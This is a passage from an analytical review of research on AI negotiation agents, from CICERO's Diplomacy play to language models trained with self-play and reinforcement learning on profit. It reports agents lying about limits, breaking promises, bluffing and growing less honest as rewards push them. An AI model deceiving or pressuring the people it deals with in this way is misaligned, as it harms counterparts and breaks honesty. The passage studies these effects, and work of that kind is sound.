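The same laboratory had earlier tried plain self-play in a version of Diplomacy without talk, but the agent did badly with people because it didn't play the way its human allies did. For CICERO, the researchers therefore penalised moves that strayed too far from human play. This resembles the KL penalty on a language model's output, but it applies to moves instead of words. The practice games also contained no conversations, because simulating them would have taken a huge amount of computation, so the reward for winning couldn't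 directly teach CICERO any way of talking, whether polite or threatening.

During a real game, the planner predicts the other players' orders from the board and the conversations. It then picks the orders a that maximise

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

Here u(a) is CICERO's expected share of the final score, and τ(a) is the probability that a person in the same position, after the same conversation, would give those orders. The second term favours orders that fit what CICERO has said. Suppose that, after agreeing to a truce, people keep it 90 times in 100 and attack once in 100. The second term then favours the truce by 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.0135. Taking the formula at face value, CICERO would break the truce if it expected the attack to add more than 1.35 percentage points to its share, when an average player's share is about 14.3 per cent. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in the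 paper's supplement that the term made CICERO prefer consistency with its dialogue when several actions had similar predicted values. The term could change a close decision, but it didn't prevent CICERO from breaking an agreement when it expected to gain enough.

### The plan shaped the messages

A language model that only imitates Diplomacy players will also imitate their lies. To control what CICERO's model wrote, the researchers attached an "intent" to each message in the training data, meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended there. The model learned to write messages that matched these intents. In play, the planner supplied the intent, so the model based its message on the orders CICERO planned to give that turn.

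The researchers used a separate model to label each training message with the orders it implied. If a player wrote "I'll support you into Holland" and then attacked, labelling the message with the player's real orders would have taught the model to offer support when it was planning an attack. They trained the labelling model on a "truthful" subset of the games, which left out the 5 per cent of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely the next turn was to bring a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". On a test set of 194 messages, the labels matched the content 97 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent without this restriction and 77 per cent for the simplest version.

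Only the labelling model learned from the truthful subset. The model that wrote CICERO's messages still trained on human lies, but with labels describing what the liars claimed.

CICERO's message also reflected what it wanted the recipient to do. From the orders that the recipient might plausibly give, the planner chose the ones that would most benefit CICERO. Several filters then checked the drafts:

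- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense.
- A plan check removed drafts that made CICERO's planned orders seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted the plan, it caught 65 per cent of the contradictions and also discarded 24 per cent of the other messages.
- A value check ran about 15 per cent of the time, when the wording seemed to matter most for the score. It estimated how the recipient would respond to each of eight drafts, discarded the three that were worst for CICERO and picked one of the others at random.
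- Word lists removed insults and other offensive language.

The value check was the only place where CICERO's payoff influenced its choice of words, and the effect was small. If one of the eight drafts is a threat that would work well, and the check discards three of the others, the chance that CICERO sends the threat rises from one in eight to one in five. But the language model's weights stay the same, so it is no more likely to draft a threat next time. Payoff training would change the weights, so each successful threat would make further threats more likely.

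### Results against people

CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. It faced 82 opponents and sent 5,277 messages. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. Because the players' scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, CICERO's success lowered its opponents' average, so a fairer comparison is with the 14.3 per cent each player would get from an even split.

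Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but opponents didn't know an AI was in their game.

It's harder to say how much the talking helped. Brown and colleagues compared CICERO's final orders with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. Conversation raised the number of supported moves that CICERO coordinated with another player from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Human players averaged 3.5. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, some of which could send messages. Compared with sending random messages, the best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which wasn't statistically significant. Playing as France instead of Russia gained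 2.8. If messages affected the score so little, training an agent on its payoff in those games would have given it little incentive to learn threats or any other way of talking.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had achieved human-level play by controlling CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* also quotes a 2022 statement by M. Lewis, apparently the Mike Lewis who worked on both CICERO and the "Deal or No Deal" agents, that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab". *AI Deception* disputes both claims, using messages from CICERO's games.

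In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England against an invasion there. When England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they could now attack. CICERO won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another case, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and when the human player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to betray it.

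CICERO's design allows some of these reversals. It matched its messages to its current plan, but it made a new plan every time it sent or received a message and played the latest one at the end of the turn. Suppose CICERO tells England that it will leave Belgium alone. Germany then offers to help CICERO take Belgium, and CICERO's new plan is to attack. England loses Belgium, even though CICERO's message was honest when sent. No rule required CICERO to warn England, and the value check could even remove a warning, because it filtered out messages that gave useful information to an opponent.

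The North Sea case is harder to explain this way. As *AI Deception* points out, CICERO made its promise to England after it had planned the attack with Germany, so it hadn't simply changed its mind. The limits of the intents may explain the promise. The planner chose only the current turn's orders, while a model trained on human games filled in the intended orders for later turns. That model predicted what people's messages would imply, so a promise about the future could reflect what a human player would say instead of anything CICERO planned to do. The plan check also missed about a third of the contradictions in its test. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

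The survey's most quoted example probably came from imitating human players. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked CICERO where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner couldn't have chosen this false answer because it only dealt with orders on a map. Brown and colleagues had noticed that their model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players often chat about theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

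CICERO's messages mostly matched its plans at the time, so "largely honest" is defensible by that narrow standard. It was much less reliable at keeping its promises, and a reward for winning gave it a reason to break them whenever a better move appeared. The phrase "never intentionally backstab" therefore suggests a loyalty that the planner didn't have.

### How often CICERO broke its word

The cases in *AI Deception* don't show how common such behaviour was. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure it in 24 new games. Between two and four people played in each game, copies of CICERO filled the other seats, and the players knew they would meet a bot. CICERO won 20 of the games. But it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance.

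Before each round of talks, the players recorded their planned moves. The researchers used a program to extract proposed and promised moves from the messages. If a player committed to a move and didn't make it, the program counted a broken commitment. If a player adopted a move that someone else had suggested and that wasn't in the original plan, it counted a successful persuasion. People also marked incoming messages they thought were lies.

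| Who wrote to whom | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages the reader thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% | Not recorded |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% | Not recorded |

By this measure, CICERO broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They were poor at spotting lies, correctly identifying only five in 2,276 messages between people.

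The program was also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51 per cent of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29 per cent of those that experts found. It looked only at specific moves, so it couldn't detect a player who proposed an alliance in bad faith, and it often missed deception that built up over a long conversation, as the North Sea trick did. The low rates are evidence against CICERO lying constantly, but they don't rule out occasional elaborate deceptions that decided a game.

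CICERO was also half as persuasive with people as people were with each other. A successful threat would count as persuasion, because England would move a fleet it had planned to leave in place. But the measure doesn't separate moves people made out of fear from moves they made because the suggestion helped them.

### A sincere threat passes an honesty test

Honesty constraints compare what an agent says with what it believes or plans. France's message to England about Belgium is honest if France plans to help Germany when England refuses, and a lie if it doesn't. A perfect lie detector would therefore catch the empty threat but let through the sincere one, which is more dangerous to England.

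This still rules out some threats. In the split of 10, carrying out the threat after a refusal would only lower A's payoff further. If A deals with B only once and cares only about its payoff, it can't honestly threaten to do so. But an honest A can make the threat if it has bound itself to act, wants to protect its reputation for later negotiations, or would benefit from carrying it out. Carrying out a threat is often beneficial in Diplomacy, where taking a region from a neighbour increases one's own score.

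Honesty could make the remaining threats more effective. If B knows that A never bluffs, B has good reason to believe A's threat and yield. A developer who trains an agent to be honest and advertises its honesty may end up with one that threatens less often but gains more from each threat.

CICERO's plan check was cruder than a full honesty test, because an intent contained only one set of orders for each player. "Leave the Channel, or I'll help Germany" covers two cases, one where England leaves and one where it refuses. If CICERO was already planning to help Germany, the message would probably pass the check. If it was planning not to help Germany because it expected England to leave, the check might reject the message, even if CICERO would have helped Germany after a refusal.

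None of the filters that Brown and colleagues list was designed to catch threats. The word lists blocked abuse, but Diplomacy players constantly discuss attacking each other, and the researchers deliberately allowed messages such as "Let's attack France". The value check probably still discouraged some threats. All players submit their orders at once, so when France warns England about Belgium, it also tells England where to defend, which can make the attack less likely to succeed.

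CICERO probably made fewer threats than it would have if training had rewarded its messages for the payoff they brought, because its planner couldn't choose to make a conditional threat and its practice for winning involved no conversation. Any threats it did make most likely came from imitating human players. This is a judgement about the design, because the published results don't count threats. Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated threats as part of the messages' meaning, but they reported only lies, broken commitments and persuasion. A useful test would be to count the messages that make an attack on the recipient conditional on what the recipient does, then compare CICERO's rate with that of people in similar positions.

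### Partners who punish broken promises

Honesty can also come from how other players respond. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, by Kramár and colleagues (2022), studied Diplomacy agents that negotiated through a fixed protocol instead of free conversation. The agents had learned from human games and improved through reinforcement learning. Agents that broke agreements on joint plans gained an advantage, but it shrank sharply when their peers punished them.

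A player who breaks an agreement can expect others to turn on it, and this punishment is a form of conditional harm. Under the moral baseline, it differs from extortion because it enforces an obligation the agreement created. An agent that could never warn of such punishment or carry it out would be an easier target for partners who break promises. A rule against threats would have to distinguish "keep our agreement or I'll stop defending you" from "give me Belgium or I'll attack".

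CICERO was poor at punishing other players because it didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people told 273 deliberate lies to CICERO and 45 to each other. People sent CICERO more than twice as many messages, but they also lied to it at a higher rate, in about 5 per cent of messages compared with 2 per cent of messages to people. The researchers suggest that players believed CICERO wouldn't hold grudges.

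CICERO's planner can also help its partners detect deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) compares a player's proposal with the moves that CICERO predicts and treats a mismatch as a possible sign of deception. This method might help a recipient avoid a false ally, but it would not flag a neighbour who announces an attack and intends to carry it out.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game with conversation. To study promises, the researchers tracked each model as France over eight games. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified and classified the promises, and another checked whether France's next orders broke them. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 favoured promises of neutrality, while Kimi K2 made twice as many promises to join an attack as the other models did. Overall, the models most often broke promises to support another player or join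 an attack.

Checking only the next set of orders misses a betrayal two turns later, and it counts an honest change of plan as a broken promise. The researchers also measured how aggressive the models' messages were over the course of the game, and found that models increasingly treated all the other players as enemies as they became dominant. This is closer to the question of threats, but measuring aggression is a poor substitute for counting threats. A player can insult a neighbour without demanding anything, or threaten one calmly by offering to leave Belgium alone in return for the Channel.

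## What does self-play with AI feedback teach language models?

CICERO's reward for winning shaped its moves on the board but had little effect on its messages. Other researchers have given models feedback on what they say. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two language models haggle over a balloon while a third model criticised one of them. They added the criticism and the record of earlier games to that player's prompt for the next game, without changing the model's weights.

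### Coaching between games

The seller always opened at 20 dollars and the buyer at 10, so sensible deals fell between those prices. After each game, the critic, which ran on the same model as its player, read the transcript and gave that player three suggestions for getting a better price. A fourth model read the latest messages and decided whether the two sides had a deal.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, inspired this set-up, but "self-play" describes it only loosely. The opponent was always OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which started every game with no memory of the last. A GPT-4 seller therefore never played against a copy of itself, and no opponent learned to resist it.

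These results come from models that companies have long since replaced. Cohere's command model didn't understand the game. For example, as a seller it turned down 10 dollars but offered to accept 8. AI21's Jurassic-2 could bargain but didn't respond to the critic's feedback. Anthropic's Claude Instant improved for one round at most, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 could improve over several.

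Across 500 games, one round of criticism raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average selling price from 16.26 to 17.03 dollars, Claude Instant's from 14.74 to 15.98 and Claude 1.3's from 15.40 to 16.98. Improving was harder for buyers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant, the two weaker models, cut the price they paid by 50 cents or less, while Claude 1.3 cut it by 1.20 dollars and GPT-4 by 3 dollars. Tips picked at random from a list of ten that the researchers wrote helped sellers about as much as the critic did, so the critic probably gave ordinary haggling advice rather than special insight into the opponent.

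Better prices came with more failed talks. All four sellers closed fewer deals as the rounds went on, and buyers who pushed the price down were also more likely to end without a deal. If the balloon is worth 10 dollars to the seller, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain per sale rose from 6.26 to 7.03 dollars, and losing one sale in nine would cancel that improvement. The researchers had asked the critic for advice on getting a better price in the next game, so its instructions gave it no reason to avoid losing sales.

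### What the critic recommended

Most of the advice belongs on the lower rungs of the ladder of tactics.

| Advice | What the player did with it | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor high | The seller claimed that the balloon was worth 25 dollars and offered it for 20 | Extreme opening offer, backed by an unsupported claim |
| "Flinch" at the other side's offer | The buyer acted surprised and said "I saw a similar balloon at another store for $14" | Bluff about an outside option |
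| Be willing to walk away, and mention "other interested buyers" | The seller claimed that 15 dollars wouldn't cover its costs | Advice to announce a departure, answered with a bluff |
| Stay silent before replying | The buyer typed a pause, then agreed to 13 dollars | Below the first rung |
| Split the difference | With offers at 15 and 18, the seller proposed 16.75 | A compromise, though the midpoint is 16.50 |

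The critic recommended a false claim when it told the seller to mention rival buyers, because the game had only one buyer. But the seller, Claude Instant, had bluffed before it got any advice. In the first game, it gave 18 dollars as its lowest price and then sold for 16. After the advice, it said it had to charge at least 17, and it got 17. The criticism made its bluffing more elaborate. None of the printed advice involves harming the buyer.

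### Scoring more than the price

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, gave buyers a score to aim at instead of a critic's tips. MERIT adds three parts, with roughly equal weights:

- The buyer's share of the surplus.
- How far the price fell from the seller's opening figure towards the seller's cost.
- How closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted.

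The researchers set the weights by showing 180 people pairs of negotiations and asking which was better. MERIT predicted their choices better than profit alone did. It scored 0.80 against 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

MERIT's score leaves out the seller's gain, and a lower price raises two of its three parts. The third part, however, reduces how much risk is worth taking. If the seller of the desk first asks 70, buying it for 50 scores about 2.2 and buying it for 45 scores about 2.6. The published averages appear to count a failed negotiation as zero. A buyer rewarded for its payoff should hold out for 45 as long as that adds less than a one-in-three chance of losing the deal. Under MERIT, the limit is about 15 per cent.

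The results are consistent with that calculation. Six models from around late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as buyers and bargained with a seller that ran on DeepSeek V3.2. When they haggled over one product, the feedback raised their average score from 1.58 to 1.75, and they still closed about 96 per cent of their deals. With several products on offer, the score rose from 1.54 to 1.79 and the deal rate from 92 to 96 per cent. Fu and colleagues' players closed fewer deals as they got better prices, but on average these buyers improved their scores without losing deals.

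But MERIT did not make the buyers candid. In one sample of private reasoning, a buyer with the feedback estimated the seller's cost, calculated its own score and concluded, "I need to make them think I might walk away." A buyer without the feedback also planned to hint at leaving. Eight of the nine simulated markets allowed both sides to misrepresent things, and the buyers did better when the rules allowed misrepresentation.

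*EvoEmo* (2025) uses a cruder kind of selection to evolve emotional styles for price negotiators, favouring those that bring higher payoffs. Its sellers came to use psychological pressure and mild deception. The paper's explanation is that the selection process finds such tactics easily and the payoff includes little or no penalty for using them. But "psychological pressure" could mean anything from false urgency to a threat.

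### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed the critic and let each agent coach itself. Two bidders compete for a client's contract. In the paper's example, the client wants a shopping website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. After a session, the agent learns the outcome, reflects on why it won or lost, and writes a new strategy, which goes into its instructions. Its weights don't change.

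GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A second copy audits the bidders by comparing their statements with their true costs and abilities. The audit matched human judgement well in a check of 50 sessions. The researchers ran 50 scenarios with six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, under two sets of instructions. One permitted lying. The other only told the bidder to highlight its strengths and persuade the client, which can show whether deception grows without prompting.

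| Average of six models, with no mention of deception | Before the rewrite | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns that contain a falsehood | 48% | 63% |

Deception increased on all three measures for all six models, without anyone asking for it. But the agents were already lying in nearly nine out of ten sessions, so the rewriting mostly spread their lies over more of the conversation.

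The jump in wins is harder to interpret. The "before" figures are the same as those from a test in which each bidder sent a single proposal. The two bidders' win rates in that test add up to only 4 to 12 per cent, so the client seems to have rejected both most of the time, although it was instructed to name a winner. When bidders debated over several turns, one of them always won. If the rewritten bidders also had several turns, the longer format would explain part of their success.

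Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that rivals can't displace it once most of a population has adopted it. Each agent rewrote its strategy only once, which is too little to support that claim. They also compared agents that reflected freely with agents they steered towards honesty or deception, but they ran this comparison with lying permitted, on ten scenarios and three models. The agents steered towards honesty still made false claims, although their advice said "Do not lie". With this advice, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after free reflection, though in fewer turns. The researchers took this as a sign that honest bidding needs more rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of falsehoods.

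The finding about transfer is more useful. Strategies that Gemini and Qwen agents developed in one scenario, when encouraged to deceive, won every bid in nine new scenarios. Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67 per cent. The likely reason is that promising whatever the client asked for works for websites and wedding catering alike, as long as nobody has to deliver. Bidders here never had to, so lying never lost them a later contract.

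### Training on the model's own best games

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, changed the model's weights. They used the "Deal or No Deal" game of books, hats and balls. In each of up to ten rounds, they had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, then trained it to imitate the records of players who had scored above average. Each player's reward was X + λY, where X is its own points and Y the other player's. Setting λ = 0 rewards only a player's own points, λ = 1 rewards the two players' total, and λ = −1 rewards a player's lead over the other.

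Under the payoff reward, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. Nearly all of the gain came from reaching agreement more often. Before training, 6.8 per cent of self-play games ended in a valid deal, because the model invented items or entered divisions that didn't match. After training, 96.4 per cent did. With people, the rate rose from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent. Dividing the scores by those rates gives about 6 points per deal with people both before and after training.

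This kind of self-play made the models more cooperative, in the modest sense that they closed more deals, but hardly changed how much they extracted from their partners. The payoff reward that He and colleagues tested in the same game had the opposite effect, raising the agent's points per deal while most of its human partners walked away. The difference comes partly from where the models started. When the average score is 0.4, almost any deal beats it, so the filter mainly selects games in which the players reached a deal. If a model already closes its deals, as newer ones do, the filter would have little to select on except who got more.

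Honesty also appeared to improve. GPT-4 judged 27 per cent of messages false or inconsistent before training and 6 per cent after. But the count includes impossible proposals and broken agreements as well as lies about an item's value, so much of the decline may reflect fewer mistakes.

Rewarding joint welfare raised the score with people from 4.6 to 11.6. The competitive reward failed because copies of the model learned to enter the items that the other player should receive, which works if both players make the same swap. People didn't swap them, and in preliminary tests about 95 per cent of their games with this model ended without a deal.

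More recent experiments with stronger optimisation found more greed. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning with several agents consistently drove language models from different families towards greedy policies in social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma. A method called Advantage Alignment taught them to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, and the resulting agents resisted even opponents trained to exploit them. These games reward moves, so the results show how training affects an agent's greed but not its messages.

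### What the partner teaches

In the split of 10, A gains from a threat it always carries out only if the partner yields more than about 71 per cent of the time. With the same model and reward, A would therefore learn to threaten if trained against a copy that nearly always yields, and learn not to if the copy resists half the time.

A filter like the one Liao and colleagues used would discourage threats less than the reward itself would. It discards games that ended at −1 and games that ended at 4 alike, so it penalizes a disastrous threat no more than a mediocre deal. If about half of ordinary games pass the filter, threats will spread whenever they work more than half the time.

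Self-play may later correct this. When a copy of the model refuses an empty threat and still gets a good deal, the filter can keep the record of that negotiation, and the model learns to refuse. But if the threatener carries out its threats, every refusal ends badly for the target, and the filter discards those records, leaving the model with no examples of successful resistance.

This is an inference from the mechanism, because none of these studies trained the same negotiator against both a yielding and a resistant partner. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of game. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared opponents and found that weak ones can trap a model in poor strategies, while self-play worked best. It measured wins but not how the models won them.

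Oh and colleagues also saw the same tactic fail in different ways with different partners. A simple program raised a buyer's offers step by step from half its budget to all of it. As the seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept negotiating until the talks reached an impasse, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 tended to walk out early. A buyer that learned only from Gemini might conclude that stalling only uses up time.

None of the four main studies, by Fu, Liao, Ying and Oh and their colleagues, reports how often its agents made threats, and their measures would mostly miss any threats. Prices and win rates don't show how an agent achieved them, and the auditor in the bidding experiment looks for false statements, so it wouldn't flag a sincere threat.

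Counting threats would be fairly easy with partners whose behaviour the researchers control. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated counterparts with known limits and fixed rules, including an adversarial type. They argue that when one language model bargains with another, nobody can separate the first model's skill from the second's quirks. They used the counterparts for evaluation and included no harmful actions, but researchers could add one and set how often the counterpart gives way. Training the same model against one counterpart that yields half the time and another that yields nine times in ten would directly test the 71 per cent threshold.

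## What does reinforcement learning on profit teach language models?

Fu and colleagues coached their players without changing the models' weights, and Liao and colleagues used a filter that treated a disastrous negotiation no worse than a mediocre one. In 2026 several groups trained negotiators with full reinforcement learning, in which both good and bad outcomes change the weights. Most of their models could already close deals before training, so in a negotiation over price alone, much of any further gain had to come from the other side's share.

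### A buyer trained on price

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, to buy products as cheaply as possible. They used 930 products from a collection of Amazon price histories, 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer has a private budget and the seller has a private cost. The buyer can send up to six messages, each with private reasoning, a short remark to the seller and a formal move, which can be a bid, an acceptance, a rejection or an exit.

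The buyer's reward is its share of the surplus, with 0 for an impasse and −1 for a bid above its budget. In some scenarios the budget is lower than the seller's cost, so any purchase scores below zero, which teaches the buyer to leave. The seller is an untrained copy of the same model.

Training ran for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, and the buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

1. Up to round 12, the buyer learned to open far below its budget. Before training it had opened close to it.
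2. From round 12 to 20, it opened so low that sellers walked out, and its average reward stalled.
3. From round 20 to 30, it raised its openings a little and closed more deals.
4. From round 30 to 60, it lowered them again, but this time about 90 per cent of the feasible negotiations still ended in a deal.

On the 128 test products, the trained buyer beat every model that the researchers compared it with, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

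| Buyer | Average reward | Talks that ended in a deal | Share of the surplus in completed deals | Talks with a bid over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning at length | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0% |

The comparison gives the trained buyer an advantage, because it had spent about 31,000 negotiations learning how this particular seller behaves, while GPT-5.4 had no practice against it. Some of the trained buyer's skill carried over to a different seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer averaged 0.41 and a GPT-5.4 buyer averaged 0.18. However, the trained buyer reached a deal less often, in 75 per cent of negotiations against 91 per cent for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

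Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to "sophisticated" persuasion, but their evidence is thin. They infer persuasion from prices, deal rates and conversation length, and print only one conversation by the trained buyer. They write in the main text that conversations grew longer in this phase, but report in the appendix that they settled at a shorter length whenever a deal was possible. The buyer may instead have learned how low the seller would go.

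### The 30-dollar deal

In the one printed conversation, the trained buyer had 56 dollars to spend on a 70-dollar cologne and called 30 its best offer. At a price of 30, it saved 26 of the 32.76 dollars between its budget and the seller's cost of 23.24, which scores about 0.79. The untrained model, negotiating over the same bottle, opened at 50 dollars, then told the seller that 56 was its maximum and paid 56, which scores 0.

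When the buyer bluffed "I can go no higher", it implied that it would leave if the seller refused. It was probably bluffing about leaving too, because that would have earned it nothing, while a deal at the 35 dollars the seller had just suggested would have scored 0.64. The bluff was worth trying as long as it lost the deal less than 19 per cent of the time (5/26). Like other announced departures, it was hard bargaining and not a threat.

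It is also unclear how much the buyer's bluff achieved. The seller had bluffed in its first reply that it couldn't go below 30 dollars, and the buyer's last offer only met that figure. But in its private reasoning, the seller mentioned that the buyer had capped its offer and that accepting avoided the risk of losing the sale.

The buyer's opening line can be traced to its instructions. Liu and colleagues gave every buyer a sample message in which a shopper says their budget is tight and offers 10 dollars for an item listed at 15. The trained buyer opened with the same plea and the same 10 dollars for an item listed at 70. The untrained model, given the same sample, opened at 50. In this conversation, at least, training seems to have strengthened a move that the prompt supplied, though we can't tell from one conversation how often that happened.

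### A seller told to threaten

Liu and colleagues also tested their buyer against a seller instructed to be mean and aggressive and to use "insults, threats, and harsh language". The trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.50, and its deal rate from 92 to 73 per cent. The untrained model averaged −0.16. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.13 in one of the paper's tables and 0.23 in another, both below the trained buyer's average.

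The researchers present this as a test of how well a buyer withstands abuse. The same results also show roughly whether the abuse benefited the seller. When a deal closes, the two sides' shares of the surplus add up to 1, so the seller's average share is about the deal rate minus the buyer's average gain.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller's average share | Hostile seller's average share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.15 | 0.23 |
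| Qwen3-30B, untrained | about 0.6 | about 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning at length | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The GPT-5.4 row uses the more favourable of its two published rewards. With the other, the hostile seller gets 0.51, which is still no gain. Hostility therefore cost the seller money against GPT-5.4 and the untrained buyer, mostly because talks collapsed, and increased its earnings only against the buyer that had learned to bargain hard. A seller trained on its own payoff would learn to drop the hostile manner if it trained against GPT-5.4, and to keep it if it trained against the hard-bargaining buyer.

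That doesn't isolate the effect of threats, since the instructions mixed them with insults and rudeness, and the seller had no way to do harm. A third seller, which was stubborn but not abusive, put more pressure on the buyers than the hostile one did. It averaged about 0.27 against the trained buyer, slightly more than the hostile seller. It also drove the untrained buyer over its budget in 37 per cent of talks, compared with 19 per cent for the hostile seller and 10 per cent for the ordinary one.

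### Honesty scores and harder offers

Miceli-Barone and colleagues set out to measure deception as well as price. In each round of their game, the buyer and seller each submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer and seller haggle over cheap groceries such as rice, salt and bananas. The researchers control what each side knows, and in some games one side knows both price limits while the other knows only the range in which its opponent's limit falls.

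GPT-5.2 acts as judge and sees the messages, the offers and both sides' true limits. It scores honesty from 0 (outright lies about one's limit) through 2 (withholding information without misleading) to 4 (helping the other side against one's own interest). Before training, five current models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were the better-informed side. They often misled their opponents, but the less informed side still usually took more of the surplus. For example, a buyer facing a fully informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller got 70 per cent of it.

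The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Its reward was its own share of the surplus, or zero for an impasse. They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit the size of each update. The table gives the results for games in which the trained side knew both sides' limits and faced an untrained opponent. For honesty, the researchers report changes but not starting scores.

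| Trained side | Method | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer went from keeping 63 per cent of the surplus to losing a little on the average negotiation, so it would have done better to buy on the open market. No threat was needed to make it bid more than the goods were worth to it. Training also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, by 13 percentage points for the GRPO seller and 28 for the CISPO seller, and each lost deal wasted the whole surplus.

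Training both sides didn't cancel this out. When one set of trained weights played both buyer and seller, prices mostly moved towards the seller and fewer deals closed than before training. The paper's main text says total welfare fell by up to 0.14 of the surplus, but in the detailed results that figure is for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer. When both sides used the trained weights, the fall was about 0.08. The seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, while the buyer's changed much less. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* expected gains in coercive skill to cancel out when both sides improve. The gains here were in ordinary hard bargaining, and they left the two sides with less in total.

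The wording hardly changed. In a negotiation over a sack of salt, the untrained seller offered "a fair price" and asked for 5.50 dollars. After self-play training, it proposed "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for 7.00. The deal closed at 6.50, above the buyer's limit of 6.17.

The rules of the game help explain this. The price is the midpoint of the two offers, so a lower bid cuts it directly, provided the deal still closes. On the desk, a bid of 56 against an ask of 44 gives a price of 50, and a bid of 48 gives 46. A message affects the price only by changing the opponent's next offer. Training raised profit the more direct way, by changing the offers.

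The honesty scores may reflect more than the trained model's truthfulness. The judge gave the salt seller 0 out of 4, the score for an outright lie about its limit, yet the seller's bland printed message doesn't mention its limit. The seller may have lied in the second round, which the researchers don't print, but a judge that sees the offers alongside the words may also mark down greed as dishonesty. When the CISPO buyer negotiated with an untrained seller, the seller's honesty score fell too, by about 0.1, although its weights hadn't changed. And when the researchers trained on the raw reward instead of ranking the attempts, the CISPO buyer's drop in honesty halved, to 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's stayed at 0.30.

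We can be fairly confident that training reduced honesty, because honesty fell for both roles and both methods in games with the same limits before and after training. The size of the drop is less certain, and so is how much of it consists of actual lies.

### Courteous sellers and ambitious openings

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) had agents negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms instead of a price alone. Some terms, such as a car's interior or a service plan, allowed trades like the one over the desk's delivery.

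Four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model were trained as sellers. The reward runs from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, minus small penalties for garbled messages and long talks. Ending without a deal scores −0.3, so the seller does better accepting even the worst contract than walking away.

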